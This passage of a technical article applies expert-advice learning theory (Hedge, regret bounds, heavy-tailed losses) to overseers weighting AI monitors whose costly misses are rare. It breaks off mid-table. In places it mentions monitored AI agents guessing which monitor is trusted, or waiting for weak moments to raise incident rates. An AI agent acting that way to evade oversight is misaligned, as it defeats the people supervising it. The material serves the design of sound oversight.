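# How overseers should reweight AI advisors whose costly errors are rare

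## What is an overseer doing when it weights advisors by their record?

Prediction with expert advice is a branch of machine learning theory about a decision maker who must repeatedly decide based on several forecasts without knowing which forecasters to trust. It provides rules for weighting the forecasters and updating those weights as results come in, along with proofs of how much the decision maker can lose by following the rules. The forecasters can be people, weather models or trading programs, because the rules don't depend on how the forecasts are made.

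Overseeing AI systems raises the same problem. A company that lets an AI agent work on its computers may set other AI systems to watch it. One might read the agent's commands, another its written reasoning. Each monitor is an *advisor* that reports every round whether something is wrong, or how likely that is. The *overseer* is the person or program that receives these reports and decides whether to check or stop something. Advisors disagree, and an overseer seldom has independent proof of which is better, but it does have their records. However, in most rounds nothing happens, and one missed warning can do more harm than thousands of false alarms. The classical rules assume that errors are roughly equally harmful, so it is far from clear that they apply here.

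### The protocol

The standard textbook treatment, by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, sets the problem out as a repeated game. Put in terms of oversight, one round runs like this:

1. Each of K advisors gives its advice, for instance "warn" or "stay silent".
2. The overseer decides what to do, using the advice and the current weights.
3. The truth comes out.
4. The overseer takes a loss, a number that measures the cost of its decision. Each advisor takes the loss that the overseer would have had by following that advisor alone.
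5. The overseer changes the weights, and the next round begins.

Steps 3 and 4 rely on a strong, unstated assumption that the overseer sees the loss of every option at the end of every round. Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015) call this "full feedback" in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*. An overseer that learns the truth only when it spends resources on a check does not have full feedback, so the guarantee below does not apply to it without modification.

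The expert-advice protocol allows any sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent picks round by round. *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) even lets the opponent see the current weights before choosing the losses. By contrast, the guarantees for learning from a fixed batch of data in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) assume that new data come from the same distribution as the old. The protocol's generality is useful for oversight because an AI agent that can guess which monitor the overseer trusts may adjust its behavior accordingly.

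If an opponent can make every advisor wrong, no rule can keep the overseer's loss low. The theory therefore uses a relative standard, *regret*, which is the overseer's total loss minus the total loss of the best single advisor in hindsight. An overseer that loses 130 over a year in which the best advisor lost 100 has a regret of 30. *Tight worst-case loss bounds for predicting with expert advice* (Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, 1994) defines the best advisor as "the expert with the least loss on the particular trial sequence". The overseer learns which advisor that was only at the end, and aims to do nearly as well without knowing in advance. A rule succeeds if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

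### From striking off to marking down

Suppose the overseer knows that one of its K advisors never errs, but not which one. It can follow the majority and drop any advisor that makes an error. Whenever the overseer errs, at least half of the remaining advisors were wrong and drop out, so it can err at most log₂ K times. With eight advisors, it errs at most three times, however many decisions it makes.

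Real advisors all err eventually, so this procedure ends up with no advisors left. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, fixed this by multiplying a mistaken advisor's weight by a fixed factor below 1 instead of setting it to zero, so that no single error removes anyone. Vladimir Vovk independently developed a closely related method at about the same time. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi find many of the field's basic ideas already present in 1950s work by James Hannan, David Blackwell and others. Freund and Schapire extended the rule from right-or-wrong errors to any loss between 0 and 1 and named it Hedge. They introduced it with the example of a gambler who lets his friends place his bets and divides the money among them according to how well each has done. The method is also commonly called *exponential weights*.

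The rule has one line:

new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

The number η is the *learning rate*, which sets how far one loss moves the weights. All advisors start with weight 1. An advisor's share is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, so the shares add up to 1.

When a decision is a matter of degree, such as how much effort to spend on checking, an overseer can average the advice, weighted by each advisor's share. When it must choose between yes and no, it can pick one advisor at random, with probability equal to that advisor's share, and follow its advice. The overseer's expected loss is then the weighted average of the advisors' losses.

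The worst case requires the overseer to randomize, though this looks odd in a safety setting. Take two advisors, one that always warns and one that never does, and an overseer that follows a fixed, predictable rule. An opponent who knows the rule can make the overseer wrong in all T rounds. One of the two advisors is right at least half the time, so the overseer's regret is at least T/2, or half an error per round, however large T is. Following the weighted majority without randomness still gives a weaker guarantee. If each error halves an advisor's weight, the overseer makes at most about 2.4 times the sum of the best advisor's errors and log₂ K. This bound multiplies the best advisor's errors, while the randomized rule adds only a small number to them.

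### Three rounds by hand

Suppose three advisors, A, B and C, each start with weight 1, and every error counts as a loss of 1. Set η to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, so that each error halves the weight of the advisor who makes it. In round 1 nothing is wrong, and only A warns. In round 2 something is wrong, and only C fails to warn. In round 3 something is wrong, and only A warns.

| Round | Shares of A, B, C | Losses of A, B, C | Overseer's expected loss | New weights of A, B, C |
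|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.5, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 |

The overseer loses about 1.48 in total. A and B each lost 1 in total and C lost 2, so the regret is about 0.48. Most of the damage came in round 3, when B failed just after earning the largest share.

A and B finish with equal weights, although A erred early and B late, because exponential weighting counts only an advisor's total loss. The kind of error doesn't matter either: A's was a false alarm and B's was a miss, but each incurred a loss of 1 and so halved the advisor's weight. The weights will treat a miss as worse than a false alarm only if the overseer assigns it a larger loss.

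This arithmetic has a Bayesian reading, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi set as an exercise. It assumes that one advisor, drawn at random at the start, is the true guide, and that in each round the truth agrees with its yes-or-no advice with probability 1/(1 + e^(−η)), independently of everything else. Each advisor's share is then exactly the probability that a Bayesian would give to its being the guide. When each error halves an advisor's weight, the probability of agreement is two thirds. So an overseer that weights advisors by their record acts as though one of them were right at a constant rate and all its errors were equally informative. The theory's guarantee holds even when these assumptions are false.

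Multiplying weights is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the method needs only one running tally per advisor. That is simple enough for a language model to do internally, which matters if the overseer is itself an AI. Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* that a two-layer transformer, the architecture behind language models, can carry out the weighted majority rule by storing the logarithms of the weights in a single memory slot. The match is exact in an idealized limit of the attention mechanism and a close approximation short of it. They also trained a small model with such a memory. On long artificial prediction sequences, it had lower regret than two far larger language models, Qwen-3-14B and DeepSeek-V3, which kept written notes between rounds. For an overseer built on an ordinary language model,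 it is probably safer to keep the tally in a few lines of code outside the model.

### The standard guarantee

For losses between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that after T rounds with K advisors

regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8

whatever the sequence of outcomes. With η set to the square root of 8 ln K / T, the right-hand side becomes the square root of (T/2) ln K. For three advisors and 10,000 rounds, the ceiling is about 74, or 0.0074 per round. Over a million rounds it is about 741, which is ten times as much in total and a tenth as much per round. Adding advisors costs little: 300 of them over 10,000 rounds raise the ceiling from 74 to 169.

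The proof follows one quantity, the sum W of all the weights, and squeezes it from two sides.

The sum of the weights, W, starts at K and never falls below the weight of the best advisor. If that advisor's total loss is L, its final weight is e^(−ηL), so the final W is at least e^(−ηL). In the worked example, the best advisor's final weight was 0.5 and the final sum was 1.25.

From the other side, the sum has to shrink whenever the overseer suffers. In each round W shrinks by a factor equal to the share-weighted average of e^(−η × loss). A classical inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding puts a cap on the logarithm of that average: it is at most −η times the overseer's loss, plus η²/8. In round 1 above, W went from 3 to 2.5. The logarithm of that ratio is −0.182, and Hoeffding's cap is −0.171. Adding up the caps over all T rounds gives

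ln(final W / K) ≤ −η × (overseer's total loss) + η²T/8

while the floor under W gives

ln(final W / K) ≥ −ηL − ln K

Combining the two and dividing by η gives the bound. The sum of the weights falls as the overseer loses, but a good advisor's weight keeps the sum from falling far, so the overseer cannot keep losing while a good advisor is present.

The bound's first term, (ln K)/η, reflects the overseer's initial ignorance and grows as η falls and the overseer learns more slowly. The second, ηT/8, reflects overreaction to single rounds and grows as η rises. The recommended η makes the two terms equal. For three advisors and 10,000 rounds it is about 0.03, which makes the rule slow by everyday standards of trust. A full error removes only 3% of an advisor's weight, and an advisor needs about 23 more errors than a rival before its weight is half the rival's.

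That choice of η requires knowing T in advance, which an overseer seldom does. The overseer can instead replace T with the current round number, so that the learning rate falls over time, but this roughly doubles the regret bound. An overseer with good reason to trust one advisor can also give it a larger share of the starting weight. In the bound on regret against that advisor, ln K then becomes the logarithm of 1 divided by that share. This lowers the bound for the trusted advisor but raises it for the others.

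The upper bound on regret can be much lower if the best advisor performs very well. Freund and Schapire show that if an overseer has K advisors and knows that the best one's total loss is at most L, it can keep its regret at or below √(2L ln K) + ln K. With three advisors, 10,000 rounds and a best advisor that loses at most 100, this bound is about 16, compared with 74 from the general formula.

No rule can do much better in the worst case when there are many rounds and many advisors. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, note that the square root of (T/2) ln K is the best possible value in the limit where both T and K grow. With only a few advisors, some improvement is possible. For two, the optimal rule, which Thomas Cover found in 1965, has a worst-case regret of about 40 over 10,000 rounds. That is about a third below the exponential-weights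 ceiling of 59, too small a difference to change how anyone designs oversight.

### What low regret leaves open

Weighting can find the best advisor in a pool but can't improve the pool, and the guarantee limits the overseer's loss only relative to that advisor's. Suppose all three monitors are wrong in 40% of 10,000 rounds. The best of them has a loss of 4,000, and the guarantee limits the overseer's expected loss to 4,074. The overseer's expected regret is then at most 74, but its oversight is useless because it can still be wrong in about 40% of rounds.

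Regret also compares the overseer only with single advisors, which can be a low bar. If one monitor catches only data theft and another catches only sabotage, and the two are equally common, each monitor alone misses half the incidents, while the rule "warn if either warns" would miss none. An overseer could have zero regret against both monitors and still miss half the incidents. The overseer can fix this by adding the combined rule as a third advisor, which raises the ceiling on regret over 10,000 rounds only from 59 to 74. The guarantee still holds because the proof assumes nothing about how the advisors work. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) singles out this property as crucial for its own use of the theorem.

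Regret also doesn't account for opponents who react to the overseer's choices. Freund and Schapire compare the overseer with the best advisor on the moves the opponent actually played. If the overseer had relied on a different monitor all along, the agent under watch might have acted differently, and the recorded losses would not apply. An overseer can therefore have low regret on a history that a better choice of monitor would have prevented.

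The guarantee limits only the overseer's total loss. The overseer can lose up to 74 more than the best advisor, and that excess can fall in any rounds, whether spread over many or concentrated in a few. When the loss in a single round is at most 1, few overseers would care which rounds the losses fall in.

### Three advisors and one rare event

This example, with figures invented for easy arithmetic, shows what changes when a single round can do great harm. A *costly event*, in which something is wrong and failing to act does great harm, occurs on average once in 10,000 rounds. A *miss*, silence during a costly event, causes a loss of 1,000. A *false alarm*, a warning when nothing is wrong, causes a loss of 1. Correct warnings and correct silence cause no loss.

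The overseer hears three advisors. The "nothing happens" advisor never warns. The detector catches 90% of costly events and gives false alarms in 1% of quiet rounds. The alarmist warns in every round.

| Advisor | Expected loss per round from misses | Expected loss per round from false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing happens" | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Detector | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Alarmist | 0 | 1 | 1 |

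The first row, for the "nothing happens" advisor, is 1,000 divided by 10,000, or 0.1. The detector misses a tenth of the costly events, which adds 0.01 to its average loss, and its false alarms in one of every hundred quiet rounds add almost another 0.01. The alarmist loses 1 in almost every round. The detector therefore has the lowest average loss, about a fifth of the "nothing happens" advisor's, which is about a tenth of the alarmist's.

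The guarantee holds for losses between 0 and 1, so it does not cover a loss of 1,000. Dividing every loss by 1,000 brings the example within that range, but the bound on regret then becomes 1,000 times larger in the original units, because the standard bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss (Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven, 2025, *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate*).

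## Why does an advisor that always reports "nothing wrong" gain weight?

In the running example, the "nothing happens" advisor loses five times as much per round as the detector, yet exponential weights can give it nearly all the weight. This can happen because the overseer uses the wrong loss, one that counts every error the same. It can also happen with the right loss, because the rounds in which silence causes large losses have not come yet.

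### When every error counts as 1

Suppose the overseer only counts errors. The advisor that always reports "nothing wrong" errs about once in 10,000 rounds, while the detector errs about 100 times, almost always by giving a false alarm. By this measure, the advisor that never checks anything is 100 times better, and it gains weight relative to the detector with every false alarm.

Hedge is working correctly when it gives this advisor more weight, because the advisor that never warns makes the fewest errors. An overseer with low regret will therefore almost never warn either.

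Meteorologists ran into this problem in 1884. From March to May of that year J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether conditions favored tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
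| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right in 2,708 of 2,803 cases, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right in 98.2% of cases and required no study of the weather. In a letter to *Science* that summer, someone who signed only as "G." wrote that an "ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%.

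Finley made 95 errors, and the constant forecast would have made 51. If Hedge had weighted the two with a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss of 1 per error, Finley would have ended the season with about 1% of the weight. But he did know something about tornadoes. Ebert and Milne (2022) calculate in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* that 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts came true, about 15 times as many as the fewer than 2 expected by chance. If a missed tornado has a loss of 3 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, the ranking reverses, with a total loss of 141 for Finley and 153 for the constant forecast.

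The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different fix in the same year. He took the fraction of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the fraction of tornado-free cases in which Finley had forecast one. The result is 0.52 for Finley and zero for anyone who always gives the same answer. In the running example, the detector scores 0.89, while the "nothing happens" advisor and the alarmist both score zero. Ebert and Milne argue that Peirce's is the only skill score in the literature that suits rare and severe events. But it doesn't account for how much harm a missed event or a false alarm does, so it can show that an advisor has skill but not that its warnings are worth acting on.

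A developer who trains a monitor for accuracy on data with few problems may unintentionally produce an advisor that always reports "nothing wrong." Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that standard learning algorithms are designed for accuracy. When all classes but one are rare, C4.5, a common method for building decision trees, often prunes the tree to a single node that puts every case in the common class.

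### When the costs are right but nothing has happened yet

Now suppose the overseer uses the right losses, 1,000 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, with a learning rate of 0.1. Each false alarm then cuts an advisor's weight by about 10%. The "nothing happens" advisor incurs no loss in a quiet round, so its weight stays at 1. Over 5,000 quiet rounds, the detector gives about 50 false alarms, and its weight falls to e^(−5), or about 0.0067. The alarmist gives 5,000 false alarms, which leave it with almost no weight.

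How much this matters depends on how the overseer uses the weights. If the probability of a costly event is q, ignoring a warning costs 1,000q on average, and heeding it costs 1 − q, because the warning may be false. Heeding it therefore has the lower expected cost whenever q exceeds 1/1,001. Elkan shows that, if correct decisions cost nothing, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a missed event. Suppose the overseer treats the share of the weight behind a warning as the probability that something is wrong, and checks whenever that share exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

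| Quiet rounds so far | Detector's false alarms | Detector's share of the weight | Chance of a quiet stretch this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 27% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.67% | 61% |
| 6,900 | 69 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.005% | 37% |

The detector falls below the threshold after about 69 false alarms, near round 6,900. The chance that no costly event has occurred by then is 0.9999 to the power of 6,900, or about one half. So an overseer that follows the theory correctly has about an even chance of ignoring its only useful advisor before the first costly event.

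When the event arrives, the detector will probably warn, but the overseer will not check. The "nothing happens" advisor then loses 1,000, which multiplies its weight by e^(−100) and gives the detector practically all the weight from the next round on. This corrects the weights, but only after the miss. If the detector also stays silent, both advisors lose 1,000 and their relative weights do not change.

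The overseer learns very little from a quiet stretch. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate should give about 69 false alarms in 6,900 quiet rounds, so those alarms are no evidence that it is worse than the overseer thought. Quiet rounds also contain no costly events for it to catch or miss. They might indicate that costly events are rarer than the assumed rate of once in 10,000 rounds, and the detector would stop being worth listening to if they came less than about once in 90,000. But a quiet stretch of 6,900 rounds has a 93% chance at that lower rate and a 50% chance at the assumed one, so it favors the lower rate by less than 2 to 1. Over the same stretch, the weights move against the detector by 1,000 to 1.

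With a false alarm costing 1, the detector drops out after roughly

ln(cost of a miss) / (learning rate)

false alarms. The cost of a miss enters only through its logarithm, which means that raising it does surprisingly little. If a miss cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold would fall to about 0.01%, and the detector would last for only 23 more false alarms, or about 2,300 more rounds. Halving the learning rate has a much larger effect, since it doubles the time to about 13,800 rounds, though the overseer would also follow the alarmist for longer at the start.

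Whether the overseer acts on a warning depends on its decision rule as well as the weights. At round 5,000 the detector has 0.67% of the weight, and the overseer with the 1/1,001 threshold still checks every time the detector warns. An overseer that picks one advisor at random in proportion to the weights, as the randomized form of Hedge does, would act on only about one in 150 of those warnings. One that follows the majority of the weight would have stopped acting on them after the detector's first false alarm, around round 100.

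The 1/1,001 rule also favors the detector because it assumes every warning is true, when only about one in 112 is. An overseer that allowed for this, and treated the "nothing happens" advisor's silence as certainty, would check only if the detector held at least about 11% of the weight. The detector would fall below that after 21 false alarms, near round 2,100, and there is an 81% chance that no costly event would have occurred by then.

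### Advisors with good records and no skill

Investors have a similar problem with fund managers. A manager can sell what amounts to insurance against an unlikely event. The premiums raise the fund's reported returns until the event happens and wipes out the fund. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, prove that a manager with no skill can use this method to copy the returns of any skilled manager. To match someone who beats a safe investment by 10% every year, the unskilled manager needs to take at most a 1 in 11 chance of ruin each year, which gives him at least a 38.6% chance of surviving for ten years. Until the crash, the two managers' records are identical, so nobody can use the records alone to tell which manager has skill.

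The "nothing happens" advisor gains weight in a similar way, by avoiding false alarms. Penalizing advisors for failure may not solve this. Foster and Young consider several ways to make fund managers pay for failure, including delayed bonuses and penalties for poor returns, and find that none separates the skilled from the unskilled. Any penalty heavy enough to keep out mimics who care only about their average earnings also keeps out skilled managers. They conclude that skilled managers must offer something besides a track record, such as openness about their strategy. An overseer has an advantage over most investors because it can often examine how an advisor works or test it on cases where something is wrong.

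"Heuristics That Almost Always Work", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes a related argument about human experts. In one story, a queen rules an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of her experts study the volcano and occasionally raise the alarm. Others consult a rock with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING" on it. After each false alarm, the queen punishes whoever warned her and promotes the confident ones, and after 500 years only the experts who consult the rock are left. The timescale is quite realistic, because at that rate the chance of 500 years without an eruption is 61%, the same as the chance of 5,000 quiet rounds in the running example.

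Alexander also identifies a harm that doesn't depend on any one advisor's weight. If an outcome is 99.9% likely on general grounds and several experts confirm it, a listener may become 99.999% sure. But if the experts all relied on those same general grounds, the listener should have stayed at 99.9%. Likewise, ten monitors that raise no alarm should reassure an overseer no more than one does, unless each of them examined the case.

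Zvi Mowshowitz, in his reply *Rock is Strong*, agrees that this happens but blames the queen. She said she wanted warnings and then punished people for giving them, so her experts gave her what she rewarded. He compares her to someone who penalizes a learning algorithm for approving bad drugs and then finds that it no longer approves any. This explains well what goes wrong when an overseer counts every error equally, but it doesn't fully explain what happens while the volcano is quiet. Even a queen who intended to punish missed eruptions a thousand times more severely than false alarms would have nothing to punish the rock's followers for until the volcano erupted.

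Beyond incentives, Mowshowitz wants the queen to have others judge whether the signs at the time justified a warning, and to become suspicious when too many years pass without one. The second test would quickly expose the "nothing happens" advisor. Over 5,000 quiet rounds, a detector of the stated quality would give about 50 warnings, so an advisor that has given none is either far better than that detector or isn't looking. A slightly less crude advisor could pass the test by occasionally warning at random.

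He also doubts that real experts could maintain a 99.9% record by always predicting no change. If a forecaster gives every upheaval a probability near zero, their score drops sharply the first time one occurs, at least if someone scores the probabilities properly.

### When silence is the better advice

Mowshowitz's most important objection is that the rock is sometimes right. Alexander also describes a port weatherman who becomes famous for never warning of hurricanes, until one sinks the ships. Mowshowitz argues that if the chance of a hurricane was still only 2% when the other forecasters warned of one, the weatherman did the town a favor, because canceling voyages would have lost it a great deal of trade. If the chance was 20%, he should have lost his job. Mowshowitz adds that the calculation is very different if the "hurricane" could kill everyone.

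Let p be the chance of a costly event in a round, H the fraction of costly events that a detector catches, and F the fraction of quiet rounds in which it gives a false alarm. Heeding the detector is better than never acting when

p × H × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × F × (cost of a false alarm)

The left side is the average loss from the misses that the detector prevents, and the right side is the average loss from its false alarms. If the right side is larger, the "nothing happens" advisor deserves its weight. In the running example, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.01, so the detector prevents nine times as much loss as it causes. It would stop being worth following if its false-alarm rate rose above 9%, or if a miss cost less than about 111. If a miss cost more than about 99,000, the overseer would do better to follow the alarmist and check every round, because the detector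 misses a tenth of the costly events.

Dividing one side by the other gives a test that is easier to use. A detector is worth heeding if it gives fewer false alarms per true warning than the number of false alarms that would do as much harm as one miss. The detector in the running example gives about 111 false alarms per true warning, below its limit of 1,000. In the port, if warnings are right 2% of the time, there are 49 false alarms for each true one, so the town should heed them only if losing the ships would be worse than 49 rounds of canceled voyages. If warnings are right 20% of the time, the number drops to 4. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks.

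This reasoning is almost as old as Finley's forecasts. In 1890 Nichols, whom Murphy quotes, argued that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might not justify an ordinary weather prediction, because the importance of the event matters as well as its likelihood. The Signal Corps had already applied similar reasoning to Finley. According to Nautilus, his superior, General William Hazen, ordered him in 1887 to stop issuing forecasts because Hazen believed they would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes.

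Hazen's decision may have been wrong, but the number of false alarms alone does not show it. In Finley's 1884 figures, there were only about 2.6 false alarms for each tornado he caught, but each warning covered a whole district, and a tornado strikes only a small part of one. A false alarm that frightened everyone in a district could have done a lot of harm relative to the damage a correct warning prevented.

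The threshold for acting differs widely between users of the same forecast. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* uses a slightly different accounting, in which the user pays for protection even when the event occurs. A user should then act when the probability exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. Studies cited in the paper put this ratio at 3% for drying raisins and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. In the running example it is 0.1%. Richardson also examined a five-day rain forecast that gave some users up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect yes-or-no forecast. Users with a ratio above 60% did as well by never acting, and those with a ratio below 20% did as well by always acting. Two overseers with different ratios can therefore be right to trust different advisors, even when they have seen the same record.

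An overseer in a long quiet stretch cannot get every number in the inequality from the record alone. Quiet rounds give a good estimate of the false-alarm rate, if the overseer knows they really were quiet. They reveal little about how often costly events occur. At 95% confidence, 6,900 quiet rounds rule out only rates above about once in 2,300 rounds. Quiet rounds contain no information about what fraction of costly events the detector would catch, so the overseer has to get that figure from tests in which something is known to be wrong.

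## What can a regret guarantee promise when rare losses are very large?

A regret guarantee helps an overseer only if it rules out behavior that the overseer wants to avoid. In the running example, an overseer that always follows the "nothing happens" advisor expects to lose 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, while the detector expects to lose 200. The overseer's expected regret is 800, so any guarantee that allows more than 800 also allows an overseer that never acts on a warning. The standard bound allows regret of about 74,000. Even the alarmist loses only about 10,000, so the bound doesn't rule out anything.

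### How the largest loss gets into the bound

A derivation by Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, shows where such a large number comes from. For any learning rate η,

regret ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) × (sum over all rounds of the squared largest loss)

where the largest loss in a round is that of the advisor that did worst. An overseer that knows only that no loss exceeds 1,000 has to assume a squared loss of 1 million in every round, or 10 billion over 10,000 rounds. With the best η for that sum, the formula gives 148,000, which the sharper constant in the standard bound halves to 74,000. If exactly one costly event occurs, however, the sum is only about 1.01 million. An overseer that knew this in advance could choose η so that the same formula gave about 1,490.

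So almost all of the 74,000 allows for the possibility that any round could be a costly event. The standard bound falls below the silent advisor's expected regret only after about 86 million rounds, which would contain about 8,600 costly events.

Mhammedi, Koolen and van Erven (2019), in *Lipschitz Adaptivity with Multiple Learning Rates in Online Learning*, note that a regret of order L√(T ln K), where L is the range of the losses, is the best possible without further assumptions. They add that if the user of an adaptive algorithm has to guess L, guessing too high by some factor reduces the effective amount of data by the same factor, and guessing too low can make the algorithm fail completely. An overseer that assumes a miss could cause a loss of 100,000, when the actual loss is 1,000, would learn as if it had 1% of its data.

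Knowing the most each advisor can lose in a round helps a little. In *Multi-scale Online Learning and its Applications to Online Auctions*, Bubeck, Devanur and colleagues (2017) studied sellers choosing among prices with different maximum revenues. They found algorithms whose regret against each option grows with that option's range instead of the largest range in the pool. The alarmist never loses more than 1 in a round, so an overseer could keep regret against the alarmist to a few hundred over 10,000 rounds. This would limit the overseer's total loss to a little over 10,000, even if costly events were far more common than expected. The guarantee against the detector would not improve, because the detector can lose 1,000 in one round.

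Freund and Schapire's bound for pools with a very good advisor does better. If M is the largest possible loss and L now stands for the best advisor's total loss, their bound becomes

√(2ML ln K) + M ln K

With M at 1,000 and L at the detector's expected 200, this bound is about 1,760. Over 100,000 rounds it is about 3,200, well below the silent advisor's expected regret of 8,000. It first falls below that advisor's expected regret after roughly 27,000 rounds. However, the overseer must know in advance how much the best advisor will lose, which depends on how often costly events occur and how many of them the detector catches. The second term, M ln K, also remains even if the best advisor never errs. Bubeck and colleagues likewise note that bounds of this kind still grow in proportion to the maximum range.

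### Limiting an average instead of the maximum

Theorists who study *heavy-tailed losses* replace the limit on the largest loss with a limit on an average. The simplest version assumes that each advisor's average squared loss, or *second moment*, is at most some number θ. The "nothing happens" advisor has a squared loss of 1 million once in 10,000 rounds and zero otherwise, so its second moment is 100. The detector's is about 10 and the alarmist's is about 1, so θ is 100 for the whole pool. A limit of 1,000 on the largest loss would, by itself, allow a second moment as high as 1 million.

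Moulin and colleagues prove that an overseer can keep its expected regret to the order of

√(θT ln K)

without knowing θ or the largest loss in advance. The running example gives this formula a simple reading. Its second moment is the squared cost of a miss multiplied by the chance of a costly event. Multiplying that by the number of rounds gives the squared cost of a miss times N, the expected number of costly events. The formula then becomes

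(cost of a miss) × √(N ln K)

The number of rounds has dropped out except through N. A million quiet rounds add nothing to this guarantee.

| | 10,000 rounds | 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of costly events | 1 | 10 |
| Expected loss of the "nothing happens" advisor | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Standard bound on regret | 74,000 | 234,000 |
| Second-moment rate, constants ignored | 1,050 | 3,300 |

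Over 10,000 rounds, the rate is about as large as the silent advisor's total expected loss, so an overseer could ignore every warning and still achieve it. Over 100,000 rounds, the rate is a third as large as that loss, and an overseer must heed the detector most of the time to achieve it. The guarantee becomes informative after a few costly events because the silent advisor's expected loss grows in proportion to N, while the rate grows only in proportion to the square root of N.

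This result limits expected regret, an average over all the ways events might have gone. An overseer experiences only one of them, and in 37% of cases its first 10,000 rounds contain no costly event. The result also requires the limit on the average squared loss to hold in every round, given everything that has happened so far. A monitored AI agent may react to the overseer's past choices, but the chance of a costly event must stay near 1 in 10,000 in each round. If the agent could raise that chance to 1 in 100 by waiting for a weak moment, θ would be 10,000 and the rate would be ten times as large.

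### The term that was supposed to be small

Overseers seldom know the largest possible loss, so researchers have built algorithms that adjust to it as losses come in. Their guarantees typically have two parts, a main term of order √(θT ln K) and an extra term proportional to the largest loss that actually occurs. The extra term is needed because a loss can be larger than any before it. Mhammedi and colleagues call this term a "negligible lower-order constant", since it amounts to about one round's loss. That description is correct when losses are between 0 and 1.

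Moulin and colleagues show that it can be badly wrong for heavy-tailed losses. Their example uses a loss that is √n with probability 1/n and zero otherwise, so its second moment is 1 for every n. Among n independent draws, the chance of at least one large value is about 63%, so the expected largest value is at least half of √n. K advisors over T rounds give KT draws, so setting n to KT makes the expected largest loss of order √(KT), even though the second moment is still 1.

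The main term grows with √(ln K) and the largest-loss term grows with √K, so the difference matters most in large pools. In the paper's version, random signs and a small added loss raise the second moment to at most 4. The main term is then about 2√(T ln K), and the largest loss is at least half of √(KT). The main term is larger with three advisors, the two are about equal with 70, and the largest-loss term is about three times the main term with 1,000.

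The running example contains this distribution, so it is less contrived than it looks. Over 10,000 rounds, the "nothing happens" advisor's loss is exactly 10 times this loss with n = 10,000. Moulin and colleagues point out that Fréchet distributions, which economists use to model extreme values, behave similarly.

Moulin and colleagues argue that for most existing algorithms, the large term in the regret bound reflects a real limitation, not just a loose proof. Those algorithms keep their learning rate below about 1 divided by the largest loss, since otherwise a single loss could destabilize the weights. Suppose one advisor never incurs a loss, while at least four others incur a small loss every round and occasionally a very large one. An algorithm with such a low learning rate takes too long to shift its weight to the good advisor. In a simplified model of these algorithms, the resulting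 regret is at least 0.29 times the expected largest loss. Moulin and colleagues avoid the large term by leaving some unusually large values out of the weight update.

If the loss from a miss has a fixed limit, the extra term eventually becomes minor. In the running example it never exceeds a small multiple of 1,000, while the main term reaches about 10,000 after a million rounds. The extra term matters most early on, when the overseer has seen at most a few costly errors and most needs the guarantee.

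### When even the average square is unlimited

The example uses a fixed loss of 1,000 per miss for simplicity, but real incidents vary in size. For some kinds of harm, the second moment (the average squared loss) may not be finite. Suppose incidents ten times as harmful are only about 30 times as rare, with no upper limit on harm. The average squared loss is then infinite, because larger incidents contribute more to it despite being rarer.

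Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, settle what an overseer can achieve in such cases. They assume only that the average of the loss raised to the power 1 + ε is at most θ, for some ε between 0 and 1. When ε is 1, this is the second-moment condition. Smaller values allow heavier tails, and the incidents just described satisfy the condition only for ε below about 0.5. The best possible regret then grows as

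(θT)^(1/(1+ε)) × (ln K)^(ε/(1+ε))

This rate is *minimax*, meaning that some algorithm achieves it in every case that meets the condition, and no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case by more than a constant factor. When ε is 1, it equals Moulin and colleagues' rate, so theirs is minimax too. For smaller ε, their algorithms are not optimal in large pools, but Shibukawa and Ito give one that achieves the minimax rate without needing ε or θ as inputs.

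Regret per round still shrinks towards zero for every positive ε, but it can do so extremely slowly.

| ε | Regret grows in proportion to | Increase in rounds needed to halve regret per round |
|---|---|---|
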